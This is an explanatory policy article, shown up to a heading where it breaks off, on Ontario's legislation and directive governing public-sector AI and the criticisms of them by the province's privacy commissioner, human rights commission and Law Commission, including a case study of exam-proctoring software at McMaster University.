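# Critiques of Ontario's public-sector AI rules by the privacy commissioner, the human rights commission and the Law Commission

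## Ontario's AI rules and the three bodies that criticised them

The Canadian province of Ontario began writing rules for its own use of artificial intelligence (AI) in 2021. The rules cover uses such as a chatbot on a ministry's website or software that helps an agency decide who qualifies for a benefit. They are set out in three documents. The Trustworthy AI Framework, which the province put to public consultation in 2021, is a policy statement. The Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024 (EDSTA) is a statute that lets the cabinet impose AI duties on nearly the whole public sector. The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive (the Directive), in effect since December 2024, is an internal rule for ministries and provincial agencies.

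The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (IPC), the Ontario Human Rights Commission (OHRC) and the Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) have criticised this arrangement. Between them, they have asked for binding rules in the statute itself, oversight independent of the government, and explicit human rights safeguards.

Much of the dispute depends on the legal difference between a statute, a regulation and a directive. The Legislative Assembly passes a statute after public debate and a vote, and must vote again to change it. A regulation is also binding law, but the cabinet or a single minister makes it under a power granted by a statute, without a vote in the legislature. (Ontario's statutes call the cabinet in this role the "Lieutenant Governor in Council".) A directive like the one on AI is an instruction from a cabinet committee to the government's own organisations. The committee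 can rewrite it, or excuse a ministry from it, without involving the legislature.

### The three bodies

The IPC has the strongest powers of the three. The legislature appoints the commissioner, Patricia Kosseim, and she reports to it rather than to a minister. In a slide deck on AI and campus mental health, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (2026) lists the laws that give the office its authority. The main ones are the province's two privacy and access-to-information statutes, FIPPA for provincial institutions and MFIPPA for municipal ones. Others cover health records and children's services. These laws let the IPC issue binding orders, such as requiring an institution to release a record. Amendments to FIPPA in 2024 also let the commissioner review how an institution handles personal information if she has reason to believe it is breaking the privacy rules. According to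 a law-firm note on Mondaq, the amendments also included new order-making powers.

The office has already used its powers on AI. Scassa's *Ontario's Information & Privacy and Human Rights Commissioners issue joint Principles* mentions formal and informal investigations related to remote exam proctoring, AI "scribes" and campus vending machines with face detection. But the privacy statutes cover personal information, so when an AI system works badly without mishandling anyone's data, the commissioner can mostly only advise. EDSTA does not fill that gap. It is on the office's list of laws, but its text never mentions the commissioner and gives her nothing to enforce.

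The OHRC is the statutory body that promotes rights under Ontario's anti-discrimination law, the Human Rights Code (the Code), which prevails over other provincial statutes unless they provide otherwise. The commission can publish policies, hold inquiries, intervene in cases before the Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario and bring its own cases there, but it cannot order a hospital or a ministry to stop using an AI system. People who believe that a system has discriminated against them apply to the tribunal, a separate body that decides cases and orders any remedy.

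The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO), an independent law reform agency, studies areas of law and can only recommend changes, which the government is free to ignore. Its ten recommendations to the legislature on Bill 194, the bill that created EDSTA, covered subjects from criminal justice to prohibited uses of AI.

### From the Framework to Bill 194

The province consulted on the Trustworthy AI Framework from 7 May to 4 June 2021. The Government of Ontario's *Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework* now words its three commitments as "no AI in secret", AI use that people in Ontario can trust, and AI that serves all the people of Ontario. The first is a promise to make clear how and when the government uses AI. The second is about defining risks and preventing harm. The third is narrower than its title suggests. It is a promise to set up processes for learning more about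 decisions made with AI.

None of this is law, and nobody can enforce it. The same is true of the six "beta" (working draft) ethical principles that the province published before the bill. Under them, AI should be transparent and explainable, good and fair, safe, accountable and responsible, human-centric, and sensible and appropriate. The Government of Ontario has since used the Framework's name more broadly. In *Using AI to better serve people in Ontario*, it counts EDSTA, the Directive and a public inventory of the AI tools in government use as parts of the Framework.

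On 13 May 2024, Todd McCarthy, the minister responsible for public and business service delivery, tabled Bill 194, the Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024. Schedule 1 contained EDSTA, which deals with AI, cyber security and children's digital information, and Schedule 2 amended FIPPA.

The bill spent five months at second reading, then passed its remaining stages in less than four weeks. According to MyParliament's record, second reading began on 28 May and ended on 29 October, when the House also limited the time for the remaining stages. The Standing Committee on Justice Policy heard witnesses on 14 and 15 November, including the IPC on the first day and the LCO on the second. Members then had until 5 p.m. on Tuesday 19 November, two working days after the last witness, to file amendments. The committee went through the bill clause by clause on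 21 November. Third reading and royal assent, the formal step that makes a bill law, both came on 25 November, eleven days after the first hearing.

The bill barely changed before it was enacted. According to the Legislative Assembly of Ontario (2024) transcript of the clause-by-clause session, government members passed two amendments to EDSTA's definitions, one updating the minister's title and the other excluding the Assembly from the Act. They voted down every opposition amendment to the AI sections, six votes to one. The law firm Dentons judged the exclusion of the Assembly to be the only notable difference between the bill as tabled and as enacted.

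### EDSTA's AI provisions, clause by clause

The AI provisions of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* are in sections 5 to 8, which are short and depend on definitions in section 1.

The Act defines an "artificial intelligence system" as a machine-based system that "infers" from its input to produce outputs such as forecasts, text, recommendations or decisions. This is close to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) definition and covers both chatbots and risk scores. The word "infers" probably excludes programs that only apply fixed, written rules, even if they decide thousands of cases. The cabinet could add such programs by regulation, because the definition includes any other system that a regulation names. The term "use" is also broad. It covers systems that an organisation builds or buys, systems that a contractor develops for it, and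 publicly available systems, so an employee's use of a free chatbot to draft letters could count.

The Act can apply to any "public sector entity", which means children's aid societies, school boards, every institution under MFIPPA, and every institution under FIPPA except the Assembly. The term therefore includes ministries, provincial agencies, hospitals, universities, colleges and municipalities.

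Section 5, which contains most of the duties, applies only to "such public sector entities as may be prescribed", and only when they use or intend to use AI "in prescribed circumstances". "Prescribed" means set by regulation, so the section imposes no duties until regulations name the organisations and describe the situations. Section 6 works the same way, with its own list of organisations and its own circumstances, but covers only actual use.

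Behind the locks are the duties themselves. None has any effect without a regulation, and each also needs a regulation to supply some or all of its content:

| Provision | Duty in the statute | What a regulation must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| 5(2) | Give the public information about the use of an AI system | What to publish, how and when; what may stay unpublished; who is exempt |
| 5(3) | Develop and implement an accountability framework | Its form and content, who holds which role, what to document |
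| 5(4) | Take steps to manage risks | The steps |
| 5(5) | Follow requirements on how to use the system | The requirements, such as a limit to specified purposes |
| 5(6) | Refrain from prohibited uses | Every prohibition |
| 6(2)(a) | Disclose information when using AI | What to disclose, how and when; who is exempt |
| 6(2)(b) | Have an individual oversee the use and provide additional information | How oversight works and what the individual must provide |
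| 8 | Conform to technical standards | The standards, and the organisations they apply to |

Some of the gaps are larger than others. The provisions on public information, accountability and human oversight at least outline a duty, and a regulation that added nothing to them would look odd. The provisions on risk, requirements and prohibited uses leave their content entirely to regulations, and EDSTA itself does not ban any use of AI. It also does not oblige the government to make those regulations, since section 7 provides that the cabinet "may" make them and sets no deadline.

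Under the Act, the minister can issue binding directives on cyber security and children's digital technology without making a regulation. The minister has no such power over AI, so any AI requirements must wait for regulations.

Even with a complete set of regulations, EDSTA would give individuals little they could enforce. Section 12 rules out any private law duty of care, which closes off one route to suing for negligence. Under section 13, a failure to comply does not affect the validity of any decision. If a future regulation required a person to oversee software that screens benefit applications, and an agency ignored it, a rejected applicant could not have the decision overturned for that reason. She would have to rely on another law. The Act also creates no offence, fine or complaint process. Section 14 does preserve other statutes, including FIPPA, MFIPPA and the Code, which prevail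 if they conflict with EDSTA.

### What the Directive requires, and of whom

The Directive is almost the reverse of EDSTA. Its duties have content and are in effect, but they reach far fewer organisations.

The Government of Ontario's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive* gives its effective date as 1 December 2024. The Ontario Human Rights Commission also dates it to December 2024, in a comparison of the Directive with principles that the Commission and the IPC published. A note on Mondaq says the government issued the Directive on 7 January 2026, but this is almost certainly a wrong date for the same document. Officials must review the Directive at least every two years, so the first review is due by December 2026.

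It opens with six principles. AI should benefit the people of Ontario. Its use should be justified and proportionate, safe and protective of privacy, human rights affirming and non-discriminatory, transparent, and accountable. The working part is a risk process. Before using AI in a policy, program or service, a ministry must:

1. write down the problem that the AI is meant to solve and decide whether using AI is justified;
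2. identify the risks;
3. assess them and settle on a risk level;
4. apply controls in proportion to that level;
5. monitor the system and keep the assessment up to date.

The Directive does not define the risk levels or ban any uses. It leaves to later guidance how the process applies to systems already running when the Directive took effect.

Ministries must also report their AI uses and the risks every year to the Ministry of Public and Business Service Delivery and Procurement, and work with it to publish a list of uses. If members of the public deal directly with an AI system, or if AI is involved in a decision that directly affects someone, the ministry must disclose this and give people a way to ask about it. However, the Directive creates no new way to have a decision reviewed. Provincial agencies have much the same duties, except that they set up their own approval processes and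 report to the ministry responsible for them.

The government oversees its own compliance with the Directive. Deputy ministers and agency heads are responsible for carrying it out, and reports go to Treasury Board and Management Board of Cabinet, the cabinet committee that issued it. The committee can exempt a ministry or agency from all or part of the rules in "exceptional circumstances", based on a business case, and the Directive does not require it to publish the exemption.

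The Directive does not apply to municipalities, hospitals, universities, colleges, school boards or children's aid societies. The government invites them to use its principles in their own policies. They remain subject to privacy law and the Code.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

All of EDSTA's AI sections are in force, but this changes little because they still do not apply to anyone. The Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 361/2025* brought sections 1 to 16 into effect on 29 January 2025, and the legislature had not amended them by mid-2026.

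The first regulations under the Act came on 23 March 2026, and neither is about AI. O. Reg. 51/26 requires most public hospitals, colleges, universities, school boards and children's aid societies to name a contact person for cyber security, assess their own defences every two years and report critical incidents to the ministry within 72 hours of confirming them. O. Reg. 52/26 applies only to school boards, which must give notice when they share a student's personal digital information with an outside software provider. Both took effect on 1 July 2026. The law firm Hicks Morley pointed out at the time that the government had issued nothing on AI (*New Public Sector Cybersecurity Governance & Student Digital Information Transparency Obligations*, 2026).

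There is no sign that it has done so since. In April, Christopher Parsons, the IPC's director of research and technology, called EDSTA "no more than an empty shell" in a talk (Urosevic, 2026, *Ontario's AI Law is an 'empty shell', privacy watchdog warns*). The OECD's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2026), a policy database entry dated 9 September, still describes the Act's benefits as depending on whether "regulations are approved". On its website, the government says it is continuing to consult on "potential requirements" for the broader public sector. A large hospital that buys an AI note-taking tool today must therefore report a critical cyber attack on its systems within 72 hours, but neither EDSTA nor the Directive requires it to assess the tool's risks or tell patients that it is using one.

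## Binding rules in the statute instead of later regulations

Calls for binding rules predate Bill 194. In 2021, the year of the Framework consultation, the LCO said the province's online catalogue of government algorithms and data-driven tools was a good start but would work much better if ministries were legally required to list their tools.

The LCO could later judge from the catalogue what a voluntary promise achieves. In March 2021 the catalogue listed eight tools, including a COVID-19 self-assessment tool, a COVID-19 screening tool for courthouses and several tools from the agriculture ministry. According to the Law Commission of Ontario's *Submission To Government of Ontario, Bill 194 Consultations* (2024), it listed the same eight in June 2024. ChatGPT was released during those three years, and it is hard to believe that the whole provincial government adopted nothing new. It is more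 likely that nobody was updating the list, though this does not prove that ministries were using other tools and concealing them.

The Directive's reporting duty has since answered part of this complaint, but only for ministries and provincial agencies.

The government can also weaken a policy commitment without a vote in the legislature. In November 2024 the LCO quoted the Framework's third commitment as a guarantee of processes "to challenge decisions made with the use of AI". On its website, the government now promises only ways to learn more about those decisions.

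### The objection to Bill 194

The IPC, the OHRC and the LCO all supported legislating on public-sector AI, but objected that Bill 194 left nearly everything of substance to regulations. Chris Glover, who led for the opposition New Democratic Party (NDP) on the committee, counted one use of the word "transparency" in the bill and 52 of "regulation".

The LCO counted three sections, covering a page and a half, in the AI part of the bill. It worried that if the Act did not tell the cabinet which subjects to cover, the regulations might leave out important ones, such as explanations of decisions or a way to contest them. It also worried that the cabinet could settle the most important questions about government AI without giving the public a chance to comment.

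The bill's preamble recognises the importance of privacy and the value of independent oversight. In the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Written Submission on Bill 194* (2024), Kosseim explained that this was not enough, because a preamble has no legal force, it gives people no rights and public bodies no duties, and courts do not read preambles consistently. She also warned that the federal government had first left the main duties to regulations in its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, until strong criticism made it change course.

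The OHRC took the same position. Its chief commissioner, Patricia DeGuire, told members on the first day of hearings that her recommendations were too basic to leave to regulations (Legislative Assembly of Ontario, *JP054*, 2024). A government member later asked whether the minister should be able to change the rules immediately as AI develops. Representatives of two technology companies said yes, but DeGuire said the minister should follow the conventions for passing legislation.

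### What the IPC wanted in the Act

The IPC wanted the legislature to set the principles in the statute and leave the details to regulations and technical standards.

Its first recommendation was a purpose clause, a section near the start of an Act that states the Act's aims and guides how courts and officials read the rest. Under the IPC's draft, public bodies would limit personal information to what is necessary and proportionate, and would have to be accountable and transparent. Their AI systems would have to be valid, reliable and safe, and to protect privacy and affirm human rights.

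Recommendation 10 would then put six principles into the Act itself. Several are more demanding than their names suggest:

- Valid and reliable: a system would have to pass independent tests before a public body adopted it, and show that it works in the setting where staff will use it. Testing would continue afterwards. The IPC wanted every other duty to depend on this one.
- Safe: public bodies would monitor a system throughout its life, and check that it can withstand unexpected events and deliberate attempts to make it misbehave.
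- Privacy protective: a public body would need clear legal authority for the personal data it uses, including training data. It would have to treat whatever the system infers about a person as personal information. Where appropriate, people could opt for a human decision-maker.
- Transparent: public bodies would tell people when they are dealing with AI and when AI has played a part in a decision about them. They would also keep enough technical information to account fully for how a system reached a result.
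- Accountable: public bodies would assess a system's risks, document their design choices and let people challenge decisions.
- Human rights affirming: designers would have to address past discrimination, since applying the same logic to everyone can continue it.

The IPC also wanted duties that grow with risk (recommendation 11). Parsons, its technology director, told the committee that a use is high-risk if it can seriously affect someone's life and the damage is hard to undo. His examples included child welfare systems, decisions to cut off benefits and scoring people for bail.

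The IPC thought that no safeguards would be enough for some uses of AI, and in recommendation 12 it asked for a list of banned uses in the Act that regulations could add to. Its examples, taken from the European Union's AI Act, were subliminal manipulation that causes harm, social scoring that leads to unfair treatment, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images, and predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from a profile of their personality or traits.

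Recommendations 3 and 4 dealt with the regulations that would still follow. The government would have to consult the public before making any, and the minister would have to consult the IPC on those affecting privacy or access to information. Both duties already exist in Ontario's health privacy law. The IPC wanted the second duty in order to prevent conflicts between laws. EDSTA sets out which law prevails when two conflict, but a school board could still receive contradictory instructions from the minister and the commissioner.

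Much of the package was not ready to enact. The IPC provided a full draft of the purpose clause but only described the six principles, the risk tiers and the bans, so somebody else would have had to turn those into clauses.

### What the LCO wanted in the Act

The LCO did more of that drafting. It made a first submission in June 2024 and proposed specific wording in November. Its most important proposed change was to section 5, which would apply to every public sector entity that uses or intends to use AI, even if no regulation named that entity.

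The LCO also proposed a compulsory AI registry. A public body would have to list any system there before using it, and notify each person subject to a decision that the system made or helped to make. Riskier systems would need a fuller entry in plain language, covering how the system works, how it supports the decision, what data trained it and what any audits found. The LCO borrowed the requirement for fuller entries from the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which already requires similar disclosure for systems in its two highest impact levels.

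The LCO's draft also required risk categories with matching controls, and a public review of the Act and its regulations within two years of enactment. That review would have been due by 25 November 2026. The LCO also asked the government to promise not to exempt high-risk systems already in use. The Directive leaves open whether those systems are exempt.

The LCO and the IPC agreed on the aim but not on where each rule belongs. The LCO argued for principles in the body of the Act, yet its draft put its general statement of them in the preamble. On the second day, LCO counsel Susie Lindsay described the preamble to the committee as an interpretive guide (Legislative Assembly of Ontario, *JP055*, 2024). By the IPC's reasoning, that statement would not have bound anyone, so the LCO's proposals depended on its changes to section 5 for binding force.

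The IPC and the LCO also differed on bans. The IPC thought some uses were so plainly unacceptable that the legislature could prohibit them at once. The LCO wanted public consultation first, followed by regulations setting the criteria for prohibiting a system. The LCO's approach would probably produce a better list, but nothing would be banned until the cabinet acted, a drawback the LCO itself saw in Bill 194.

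### A benefits-fraud tool under both versions

Suppose an Ontario city that administers social assistance buys software that scores recipients on their likelihood of fraud. Staff investigate anyone with a high score and may suspend their payments. Glover told the committee about a real example of this danger, an Australian program that compared people's annual tax records with the income they had reported to the welfare system and wrongly flagged more than 381,000 people.

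| | EDSTA with no AI regulation | The LCO's amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Does section 5 apply to the city? | No | Yes, automatically |
| What must the city publish? | Nothing | A registry entry before launch, with more detail if the tool is high-risk |
| What must it tell recipients? | Nothing | That AI contributes to decisions about them, and that they can contest those decisions |
| What must it prepare first? | Nothing | A statement of purpose, an impact assessment and a monitoring plan |
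| How must it control the risks? | No requirement | Measures to suit the risk category, including independent audits, testing and staff training |

Privacy law and the Code apply to the city in both columns, and the Directive in neither.

Of the duties in the right-hand column, only the notice to recipients has enough detail in the LCO's draft to work more or less from the first day. For the others, the province would first have to write something, such as the risk categories or the accountability framework. The LCO's wording would have required it to do so, since risk categories "shall be prescribed", but the draft sets no deadline. The LCO also proposed that no public body should buy or run high-risk AI until the regulations exist, which might have sped up the work, but it offered this as a public commitment for the government to make, not as an amendment.

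Under the draft, recipients would learn of a right to contest a decision, but the draft doesn't set up a procedure for doing so. It also leaves section 13 of EDSTA unchanged, so a missing notice would still not be a ground for overturning the decision.

### The government's case for flexibility

McCarthy's main argument was that regulations can be changed quickly. He told the committee that the government has to be "nimble and agile" because AI and cyber attacks change so fast. Will Bouma, a government member, used the bill itself as an example, since the minister had introduced it in the spring and it was still under consideration in November. He asked whether the legislature should repeat that process whenever a new threat appears.

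The minister also denied that the bill lacked principles. In his view, it built on the Trustworthy AI Framework and already reflected ideas such as no AI in secret, human judgment and risk assessment. His ministry would publish any proposed regulations on the province's regulatory registry and involve the IPC in writing them. Commissioner Kosseim called the consultation before the bill significant and collaborative, but said the government had not adopted many of her recommendations.

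Several witnesses shared the government's preference for leaving details to regulations. Roxana Sultan of the Vector Institute, an AI research institute that the province helps to fund, wanted a broadly worded Act and regulations that could adapt. Technation, a technology industry association, asked for a light touch, and its policy specialist, Prateek Sureka, opposed putting banned uses in the Act for now. Charles Finlay, who runs a cyber security centre at Toronto Metropolitan University, also preferred regulations, but he was discussing the cyber security sections.

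Kosseim accepted most of this, agreeing that detailed rules need to change and that regulations are a good place for them. But she thought Ontarians would always want government AI to be safe, transparent and accountable, so those principles did not need to be easy to change. She also argued that a regulation needs authority from its statute, so if the Act leaves out a core subject, a later regulation on it may be invalid.

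The LCO's executive director, Nye Thomas, disagreed that AI was too new to legislate on. He said that might have been true three or four years earlier, but other jurisdictions had since tried various approaches and learned which safeguards to require.

The main disagreement was about the bans. Kosseim had the stronger argument on the six principles, and even the witnesses who wanted flexibility agreed with her. When Glover asked whether the principles should go into the Act, Sultan and Angela Mondou of Technation said yes. Skaidra Puodžiūnas of the Council of Canadian Innovators, which represents technology companies, said that certainty about the rules makes it easier for firms to innovate.

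The argument that regulations are faster than legislation has also become less convincing. The legislature took about six and a half months to pass Bill 194, from tabling to royal assent, while the cabinet has now had more than two years to make regulations on AI and has not done so.

### The amendments that reached a vote

Glover proposed all four of the defeated amendments on AI principles and duties, drawing heavily on the IPC's submission. The Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *JP057* (2024), the transcript of the clause-by-clause session, records the government's reasons for opposing them, mostly in the words of one member, Brian Riddell.

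The broadest amendment would have required the minister to develop a governance framework containing the IPC's principles, with a risk assessment before any use of AI. For regulations, the minister would also have had to publish the text, allow time for comments, report to the cabinet on what to change, and consult the IPC. Riddell said the amendment largely duplicated existing frameworks and would reduce flexibility. The duplication argument was weak, since the Framework and the beta principles were not binding and the Directive was not yet in effect. However, Glover had made the amendment harder to accept by adding matters that the IPC's principles did not cover, including storage of data in Ontario and support for Ontario creators in government purchasing.

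The second amendment would have required organisations to publish the results of any compliance assessment along with information about their use of AI. Riddell objected that such details could help hackers. Glover replied that he was only asking for people to know when they are dealing with AI. Neither description fits the text very well, because the bill already required organisations to inform the public about their AI use, and the amendment added only the assessment results. Riddell's worry about revealing how the government uses AI applied equally to the government's own clause, and regulations could have kept sensitive details out under either version.

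The third would have required a process for complaints about AI systems, and records of them. Riddell said that regulations could deal with this.

The fourth was the list of banned uses, which Riddell called over-restrictive. The government had a point, because although most of the list resembled the IPC's examples, its first item was "automated decision making", with no qualification. Read literally, that would stop a public body from using AI to approve even a routine, undisputed application. The IPC had not asked for such a ban. A committee could normally strike out one item and keep the rest. But the House had limited debate on the bill, and the clerk confirmed that members could not change amendments on the floor, so they had to accept or reject the whole list.

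No member moved the LCO's main proposals as amendments to the AI sections: its registry, its notice to individuals and its risk categories. The timing may explain this. The IPC's submission had been available since June, while the LCO's wording was dated 15 November, just before the deadline for amendments.

In January 2026, after the Act passed, the IPC and the OHRC published joint principles that grew out of the May 2023 statement the IPC had asked the legislature to draw on. The principles are guidance, so a public body does not breach EDSTA by ignoring them. Parsons's "empty shell" remark, made three months later, accurately describes the Act's AI sections but is too harsh on the Act as a whole, which by then had regulations on other subjects.

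## Oversight independent of government

Even if the cabinet made AI regulations, EDSTA would give nobody outside the government the job of checking that public bodies follow them. Commissioner Kosseim objected to this "self-governing model" in the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's submission on Bill 194. The government would write the rules and supervise compliance, and organisations that broke the rules would face no penalty. She did not think Ontarians would expect this model for technology affecting their fundamental rights.

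The Act barely sets up government supervision of AI either. Its cyber security part lets the cabinet require public bodies to report incidents to the minister, but its AI part mentions reporting and record-keeping only as steps that a regulation may require, and does not specify who would receive the reports.

### What "an individual" would oversee

EDSTA's only oversight duty, in section 6, is to have "an individual" oversee the use of an AI system and provide information about it. With a suitable regulation, this would have some value, because a hospital could not run a system with nobody in charge and a patient might get the name of a person to ask.

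But the Act does not require this individual to have any training or seniority, to be independent of the team that bought the system, or to have the power to switch it off. It also does not require anyone to check particular decisions, so one manager could satisfy the section for a system that makes thousands of decisions a week. Regulations could set higher standards, but the individual would probably still be checking a project that their own employer had chosen.

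In *Bill 194 Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector* (2024), the Law Commission of Ontario welcomed the clause as a rare mandatory duty but said it could not ensure effective governance alone. It cited the New Zealand Law Foundation's argument that people harmed by an algorithm often lack the knowledge or means to challenge it, and see only their own case. A rejected applicant cannot tell whether the software also rejects most of her neighbours, but a body with access to all the results can.

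### Who should do the checking

The IPC asked for little. Its proposed clause confirmed that the commissioner keeps all her existing powers under other laws. This would have removed any doubt about EDSTA's effect on those powers without adding new ones. In November, Kosseim's *Standing Committee on Justice Policy of the Legislative Assembly Re Bill 194* again asked only for a role in AI's privacy implications.

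This fits poorly with the rest of the IPC's submission. In its accountability principle, the IPC called for an independent body that could enforce all six principles and order corrections. Those principles include safety, reliability and human rights, which go well beyond the privacy statutes, and the IPC did not say who would enforce them.

The IPC also wanted to protect whistleblowers, since enforcement sometimes depends on employees who report what they have seen. Under its draft, anyone with reasonable grounds to believe that a public body had broken EDSTA, or was about to, could report it in confidence to the commissioner or to an officer chosen by the minister. Retaliation would be an offence punishable by a fine of up to $5,000.

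Bill 194 added a narrower provision to FIPPA than the IPC had proposed. It covers only breaches of FIPPA and, as drafted, did not ban retaliation. It therefore does not help an analyst who reveals that a ministry skipped a safety test, unless the ministry also broke the privacy or access rules. The IPC's version would have protected the analyst, but the commissioner might then have received a report that she had no power to act on.

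The LCO proposed an AI Commissioner who, like Kosseim, would be an officer of the legislature. A panel with one member from each recognised party would normally have to agree unanimously on the candidate, so the governing party could not choose alone. Each organisation would have an official responsible for applying the AI rules, either the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program or someone named by the deputy head. Because these are civil service titles, the clause would need rewording for a hospital or a city.

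The LCO's draft covers the AI Commissioner's appointment in more detail than the Commissioner's duties. It gives the Commissioner whatever powers "this or any other Act" provides, but the only task it adds to EDSTA is the public review after two years. The LCO mentioned systemic oversight, policy guidance and possibly investigations only in its explanation. As written, the amendment would have created an independent official with no power to demand documents or stop a system.

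In the Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Bill 194, Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector*, DeGuire asked for the Act to set out the government's own duties and powers when a public body keeps using AI that is unreliable, unsafe or unlawful. She suggested that the government might order a pause or impose stricter testing, and she raised the point again in the Commission's *OHRC submission to the Standing Committee on Justice Policy on Bill 194* (2024). The minister cannot issue directives on AI, so stopping a dangerous system under EDSTA would probably take a cabinet regulation. A power to order a pause would be much faster, but it would not answer Kosseim's objection, because a minister might have to suspend a tool that the government had just bought.

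The OHRC's proposal could work alongside either of the others, because the minister could stop a system while an independent body investigates. The IPC's and LCO's proposals are harder to combine. If a hospital's AI tool mishandled patient records, both commissioners would have reason to investigate, and the LCO's draft does not divide the work between them. A second commissioner could also increase the risk of contradictory instructions, which already concerned the IPC.

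On the other hand, confirming the IPC's existing powers would leave out every harm that does not involve personal information. If a city's chatbot told residents the wrong deadline for a housing subsidy, hundreds of people could lose money. But if the chatbot had recorded nothing about them, the privacy commissioner would have no grounds for an order. The OHRC gave a real example from outside Ontario, where unreliable gunshot detectors sent police on high alert into marginalised neighbourhoods. Privacy law might cover any voices the microphones picked up, but not the false alarms. Residents of such a neighbourhood in Ontario could bring a discrimination claim to the Human Rights Tribunal, but they would have to know about the system and apply within a year.

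### The McMaster exam software case

The IPC's investigation of McMaster University is a good test of what existing powers can do. In January 2021 a student complained about the software McMaster used to supervise online exams. The student did not want the university to learn their name, so the IPC closed the complaint and opened an investigation on the commissioner's own initiative. The findings are in the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Complaint PI21-00001* (28 February 2024).

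McMaster used two programs from Respondus. LockDown Browser stops students from opening other files or websites during an exam and collects very little information about them. Respondus Monitor records them by webcam and microphone, and its AI analyses their facial expressions, posture, gaze and speech for signs of cheating. Instructors receive a report of suspicious moments but need permission from the university's Academic Integrity Office to see a recording. McMaster said this had happened in two cases since 2020, both of which led to misconduct charges.

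Kosseim had no objection to LockDown Browser. The main legal question about Monitor was whether McMaster needed the information Monitor collected. Ontario's Court of Appeal has held that information that is merely helpful is not necessary, and that an institution must achieve its purpose another way if it can. Kosseim found that Monitor met this standard because it collected only what it needed to work.

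That was a generous way to apply the test. Data collection could pass if the software needed the data, regardless of whether the university needed the software. Most surveillance software could pass on that basis. McMaster had an alternative. It had arranged human supervision over Zoom for 34 students in 2020–21 and 32 the following year, although doing this for every large class would have been much harder.

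The university did break the law in other ways. It scattered its explanation of what Monitor collects, and why, across several web pages, which Kosseim found inadequate as legal notice. Respondus was also using samples of students' recordings to improve its product. McMaster described this data as anonymised, but Kosseim held that a video of a student is personal information even without a name. Students had not consented to this use and would not reasonably have expected it, and the contract did not prevent it.

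McMaster's response to a draft of the report showed why an outside check matters. The university claimed complete discretion to use online proctoring for administrative efficiency and commercial viability, "irrespective of necessity". Kosseim replied that the university still had to meet the necessity test.

She recommended changes to bring McMaster into line with FIPPA, including a single clear notice. Because Ontario had no AI legislation, she also recommended extra guardrails for Monitor and asked the university to build them into any future contract. She issued no orders, and her recommendations came more than three years after the complaint, when students were back on campus. In *Ontario Privacy Commissioner Outlines Privacy-protective Steps for Use of AI*, Cardy (2024) wrote that organisations using AI on personal information had been working "in a vacuum", and treated the report as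 guidance for them.

### What the FIPPA amendments added

Schedule 2 of Bill 194 expanded the commissioner's powers in cases like this. She can demand records from an institution and order it to stop or change a practice that breaks the privacy rules, or to destroy the information it collected. Institutions must assess privacy risks in writing before they collect personal information, give her the assessment if she asks, and report breaches that create a real risk of significant harm. If the McMaster case arose today, she could probably order the university to end the vendor's use of the recordings.

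The commissioner would have less power over the vendor. The IPC had asked for authority to enter premises and to question anyone under oath, including outside contractors. It already has both powers under the health privacy law. It had also asked for a rule that companies may use personal information from a public body only for the purpose for which they received it. That rule would have applied directly to Respondus, but the bill did not include it.

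Kosseim also read the bill as letting people complain only if an institution had notified them of a breach. The McMaster student had received no such notice and would have had to hope, as in 2021, that the commissioner would act on her own initiative.

The largest gap is that the legislature amended FIPPA but not MFIPPA, so the new powers do not cover cities, school boards and other local bodies. These bodies accounted for two-thirds of the privacy breaches and complaints reported to the IPC in each of the two years before the bill. After the bill passed, Kosseim said its lack of explicit independent oversight should concern Ontarians (Singh, 2024, *New Ontario law regulating AI in public sector has significant shortcomings*).

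### The joint principles and the letter on the Directive

The Act gave neither the IPC nor the OHRC a role in overseeing AI, so they turned to guidance. They had called for guardrails in a joint statement in May 2023 and had since advised the ministry on parts of its Trustworthy AI Framework. On 21 January 2026 they released a fuller text, *Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

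The six principles have the same names as those the IPC wanted in Bill 194, but the joint text treats all six as equally important, whereas in 2024 the IPC wanted every other duty to depend on a system being valid and reliable. The joint text also covers a system from design to retirement. Under it, an institution should reassess a system before putting it to a new use, and should assign someone to pause or shut it down if it becomes unsafe.

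Kosseim and DeGuire also wrote to Michelle DiEmanuele, the Secretary of Cabinet and head of the Ontario Public Service. Their letter, the Ontario Human Rights Commission's *IPC-OHRC Principles and the OPS AI Directive*, compares their joint principles with the Directive's and describes the two texts as complementary. This is mostly fair, since the two sets largely overlap and the Directive has a principle on public benefit that the joint text lacks.

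The joint principles mainly add detail to the Directive's testing requirements. The Directive requires a system to work as intended, and the principles add the independent testing that the IPC had wanted in Bill 194. Kosseim and DeGuire told DiEmanuele that institutions should not rely on a vendor's assurances.

The Directive promises meaningful explanations of decisions. The joint principles also call for traceability, which is more technical. An institution should be able to compile a thorough account of the system, which can include the type of algorithm, where the training data came from, how people labelled it, and when the system has failed. A ministry that buys a commercial product can compile this account only if the vendor cooperates, so in practice it would have to ask for the information before signing the contract.

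A right to opt out would be a bigger change and would require ministries to keep staff available to make decisions that software now makes. Under the joint principles, people should be able to choose a human decision-maker over a high-risk automated process that could materially affect their well-being. For lower-risk automated decisions, they should at least have a right of review. The Directive gives people a way to ask questions and raise concerns, but it provides neither of these rights. Kosseim and DeGuire reproduced the passage in their comparison without commenting on it.

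The Directive and the joint principles differ most on outside review. Under the Directive, ministries and agencies answer to the government. The joint principles call for an independent body that can enforce all six principles, order corrections and receive reports from whistleblowers without fear of reprisal. Ontario has no such body for AI, and creating one would take legislation, which ministries cannot replace by following guidance. The letter nevertheless presents the proposal as strengthening accountability under the Directive. Kosseim and DeGuire may have chosen this softer description because they needed ministries to adopt the principles voluntarily.

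The two bodies "strongly" encourage institutions to adopt the principles, which are not binding. But they say they will base their assessment of how organisations adopt AI on the principles. A university under investigation could therefore expect questions about independent testing or traceability, although any order from the IPC would need a basis in privacy law.

### The Auditor General's check on the Directive

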